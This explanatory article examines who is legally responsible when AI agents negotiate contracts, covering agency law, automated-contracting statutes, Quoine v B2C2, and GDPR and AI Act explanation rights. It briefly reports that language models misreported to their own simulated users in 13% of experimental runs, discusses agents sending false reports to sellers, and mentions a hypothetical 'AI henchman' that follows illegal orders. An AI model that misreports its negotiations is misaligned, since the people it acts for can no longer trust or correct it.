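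### Why the software owes the seller nothing

An AI system is not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement's official commentary, which Kolt quotes, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program can't consent to a relationship and has no money to compensate anyone. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, adds that agency law restrains people tempted to put themselves first. The threat of a lawsuit gives a person a reason to behave, but it can't directly correct a model.

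Kolt describes the apparent consensus as being that programs can't be legal agents, though some legal scholars disagree. They point out that agency law already deals with intelligent actors who use their own discretion and sometimes ignore instructions. The commentary also says only that programs can't be agents "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later.

If the software is merely the seller's tool, the seller must answer to the buyer for what it does. But nobody owes the seller loyalty or a truthful report unless the provider's contract or consumer law requires it. A seller who hired a human could hold that person to account for a false report. Existing law makes up for much of this missing accountability on the buyer's side but little of it on the seller's.

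### Who should owe the duties instead?

One proposal is to make the provider the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers several possibilities and concludes that this is the only plausible one. In the paper's example, a fictitious literary agency uses AI to pitch authors' manuscripts to publishers, and the author's agent is the company, not its software. By contrast, a traveller who tells an airline's own AI to find a cheap flight is the airline's customer, however helpful the AI is.

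The paper also explains why this wouldn't be enough. The companies that train, host and adapt a model all shape its behaviour, and their instructions can override the user's, so the user never has the model's undivided loyalty. Complete loyalty wouldn't be desirable either, because it would produce an "AI henchman" that carried out illegal orders. Providers can also limit what they owe through their terms of service, for example by capping damages or sending disputes to private arbitration, more easily than a lawyer can escape professional duties.

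Before there were negotiating agents, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's personal data as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with users' when the company profits from users' data. This objection seems stronger for a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale its agent closes than for a provider that charges a flat fee for a negotiating agent.

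Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to AI. They treat the law as a list of harms and look for ways to prevent them in software. The fixed interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems can limit what it can do. Developers can train models to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest, training the researchers consider missing from current practice. Explanations can let a user stop an action beforehand or correct it afterwards.

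They also argue that developers can require software to inform its principal, with "little room to disobey". That is true of ordinary code that copies the buyer's last offer into the seller's report, but much less true of language models, which misreported to their own simulated users in 13% of runs in the PRESENT experiment. If the safeguards fail, the seller still needs someone to hold responsible. Kolt proposes dividing liability among those who design, operate and use an agent, though the details remain to be worked out.

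None of these proposals is settled law, but courts and legislators have begun to assign responsibility. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, gives two examples. A US court allowed job applicants' discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on an agency theory. The ruling means that a vendor, as well as the employers who use its screening tool, could be directly liable, but it doesn't establish that Workday did anything wrong. Under a California law in effect since 1 January 2026, people sued over an AI system they built, altered or used can't defend themselves by blaming the system.

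A principal's permission may not be enough for an agent to act on a platform. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts. The users had asked the agent to log in, but Amazon hadn't authorised it. The case was on appeal in June. If the ruling stands, a marketplace could shut out an outside agent that a seller had chosen for its independence, leaving the marketplace's own agent as the only option.

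### When two machines make a contract

The law is much clearer that two programs can make a binding contract. Every US state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. A federal law of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

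Calling a program an "electronic agent" doesn't make it a fiduciary. Kleinberger (2011) calls the same label in a related model statute "oxymoronic from an agency law perspective". That statute applies the label to any automated means of acting without human review, including software far simpler than a language model.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works, so the signed messages an auditor would want are also useful in court.

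The Act's rules on errors cover only part of what can go wrong:

- If a message changes in transmission, a party that used an agreed security check can escape the altered version, as long as the other side skipped the check and would have caught the change by using it.
- If a person makes a mistake while dealing with a machine that offered no chance to correct it, the person can usually undo the mistake by acting promptly and not keeping the benefit.
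- In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' own contract apply.

The second rule doesn't help when both sides use agents, because no person made the mistake. If the seller's agent reads $25 as $52 and accepts, there was no transmission error either. The seller then has to rely on the law of mistake, which usually depends on what the other side knew.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting is a newer template for national laws. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, published it with an official guide. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, but it is law only in countries that enact it.

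Article 5 protects a contract from being challenged solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's output is. If they have no such agreement, the output is the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The acceptance of $52 would therefore be the seller's action, but the seller could still bring a separate claim against the provider.

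Under Article 8, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew or should have known that the other side didn't expect it. Countries can leave this article out.

Suppose the seller's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers the bicycle for $5.20. The seller could probably get out of the sale, because anyone would suspect a mistake. If the agent instead sold for $38, below its $40 minimum, the seller would probably be bound, because the buyer had no way to know about the minimum. A price of $52 isn't unexpected in the sense the drafters had in mind, which was a result that a party would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

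The first condition may become harder to meet as evidence about AI agents accumulates. Under the guide, information about a system's design and operation is relevant to what its user should have expected. If a provider had warned a seller that the agent sometimes misreads offers, the seller would have trouble arguing that a misreading was unforeseeable.

The guide also applies Article 8 to interference by third parties and discusses the value of disclosing operation logs. But the Model Law doesn't require anyone to keep or disclose logs. Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties that exist under other laws, and the guide acknowledges that the parties may be unable to get information held by an outside provider.

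### Whose knowledge counts?

A machine has no state of mind in law, so a court that needs to know whether one side exploited the other's mistake must examine a person's state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court examined the programmer's.

The trading firm B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's outside price data. The exchange's software then treated some customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it lacked market data, and the trades went through at roughly that price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

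Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. The majority held that with *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected the fallback price to operate only when someone else was making a mistake, and had not set it to exploit one. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

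Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, disagreed. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of these trades would at once have seen that something had gone badly wrong. He thought such a trader would have, and that the trades therefore should not stand.

The difference would matter if the seller's agent offered the bicycle for $5.20 and the buyer's agent accepted at once. On the majority's approach, the buyer could keep the bargain unless whoever set up the buyer's agent had anticipated such mistakes. An instruction such as "accept anything under $10 immediately, because it's probably a typing error" would be strong evidence that they had. On Mance's approach, the buyer would probably lose even if nobody had anticipated them.

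The decision binds only Singapore's courts, and it doesn't settle whose knowledge counts when the program is a language model. Such models can answer the same message differently each time, and the engineers who trained one know nothing about this bicycle. The buyer's own instructions seem the closest equivalent to B2C2's code. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule under which a person's state of mind could be inferred from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but they left the matter to judges.

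Whatever rule courts adopt, they will need evidence of what people intended before the sale. In B2C2's case, that evidence came from the program and the man who wrote it. For AI agents, it would come from dated copies of each side's instructions and any warnings each principal received before its agent acted.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

European law already gives people some enforceable rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but those rights were designed for cases with a single decision-maker.

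Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if, for example, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 15, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

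The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

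Suppose the bicycle's seller lives in the European Union and the buyer is a shop whose agent buys used bicycles. The seller could ask how the agent used their personal data to make its offers. If the agent used the seller's postcode, the shop could rerun it with a different postcode and report whether the $52 offer changed, but it could not report what price the two agents would then have agreed on.

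It is also unclear whose decision the $52 was, because the shop's agent offered it and the seller's agent accepted it. The shop could argue that the final price wasn't a decision it made about the seller, since the seller's side had been free to refuse.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, 2023), gives the seller a partial answer. The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the Court is willing to consider steps before the final one. But a credit agency and a lender don't bargain against each other, and there seems to be no ruling yet on a price that opposing agents negotiated. The seller's safest request is for an explanation of something the shop's agent did alone, such as making a low offer or refusing a higher one.

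Two other limits exclude most small sales. The GDPR doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal or household purposes, so a private buyer owes the seller no explanation under it. Even when the other party is a shop, the price of one used bicycle may not be significant enough to qualify. A negotiated salary or tenancy would be a much stronger case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives someone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using the AI to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only certain *high-risk* systems, such as those for assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. It might cover an employer's agent that decided on terms of employment, but it would not cover an agent that buys bicycles or tents.

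The Act originally set this right to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another part of the Act but depends on the same high-risk category, so people can't safely count on it before 2 December 2027.

### Can a trade secret block the answer?

A company can't refuse an explanation under the GDPR merely by calling the information a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that the company must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case, so the person asking may not see everything. National law can't automatically exclude the right when an answer might reveal a business secret.

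In the shop example, the authority could examine the agent's $80 limit and pricing rule without showing either to the seller. It might then require the shop to explain how it used the seller's data but let it withhold the limit. This resembles the arrangement in which both principals open their records only to an arbiter, except that the shop can't opt out.

The seller would learn whether their data had affected the shop's offers, but perhaps not that the shop would have paid up to $80. The right protects people against unexplained uses of their data but doesn't entitle them to know the other side's bargaining position.

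### What lawyers and companies are drafting

The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules cover the contract under which a consumer gets an assistant and the effects of using it to make other contracts. They are broader than the UNCITRAL Model Law, which leaves out the relationship between users and providers. Both are templates for legislators and bind nobody by themselves.

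Because legislation will take time, the institute and UNCITRAL are also developing terms that businesses can put into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, published a working draft in May that the institute had not yet approved. In general, each business would bear the legal effects of what its system does, but the parties could choose an exception for "unexpected outcomes". The draft has three alternative definitions:

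- an action outside the limits or purposes that the contract sets for the system;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected;
- an action that departs from the limits or objectives that the user gave the system.

The choice of definition could determine who bears the loss if an agent sells for $38 against a private minimum of $40. Under the third definition, the seller could escape the sale even though the buyer could not have known the minimum. A dishonest seller who regretted the price could also invent a minimum afterwards. A business that agrees to this definition should therefore insist that both sides cryptographically seal their limits before bargaining. Some versions of the draft also require a party that wants to escape to give prompt notice, so that it can't wait to see whether prices rise.

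Companies are also considering what a principal should sign. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article (Colliander, 2026), summarises an October report in the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had consulted law firms about negotiating agents. According to the newspaper's sources, the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while seeking a reasonable outcome. It was also considering how often an agent should check in with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment.

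One idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's mission and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney, which authorises someone to act for another person. The signed document would cover more than the signed payment mandates, which limit a purchase but not how an agent bargains. A seller could use it to state the $40 minimum, the Friday deadline and that the agent must ask before sharing an address.

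Such a document would be good evidence of what the seller had authorised. Its value to a seller who received a false report would depend on what the provider promised in return. If only the seller signed, the document could even protect the provider by showing that the seller had consented. For the provider to owe the seller something like a broker's duty of candour, it would have to sign as well and accept liability for inaccurate reports.
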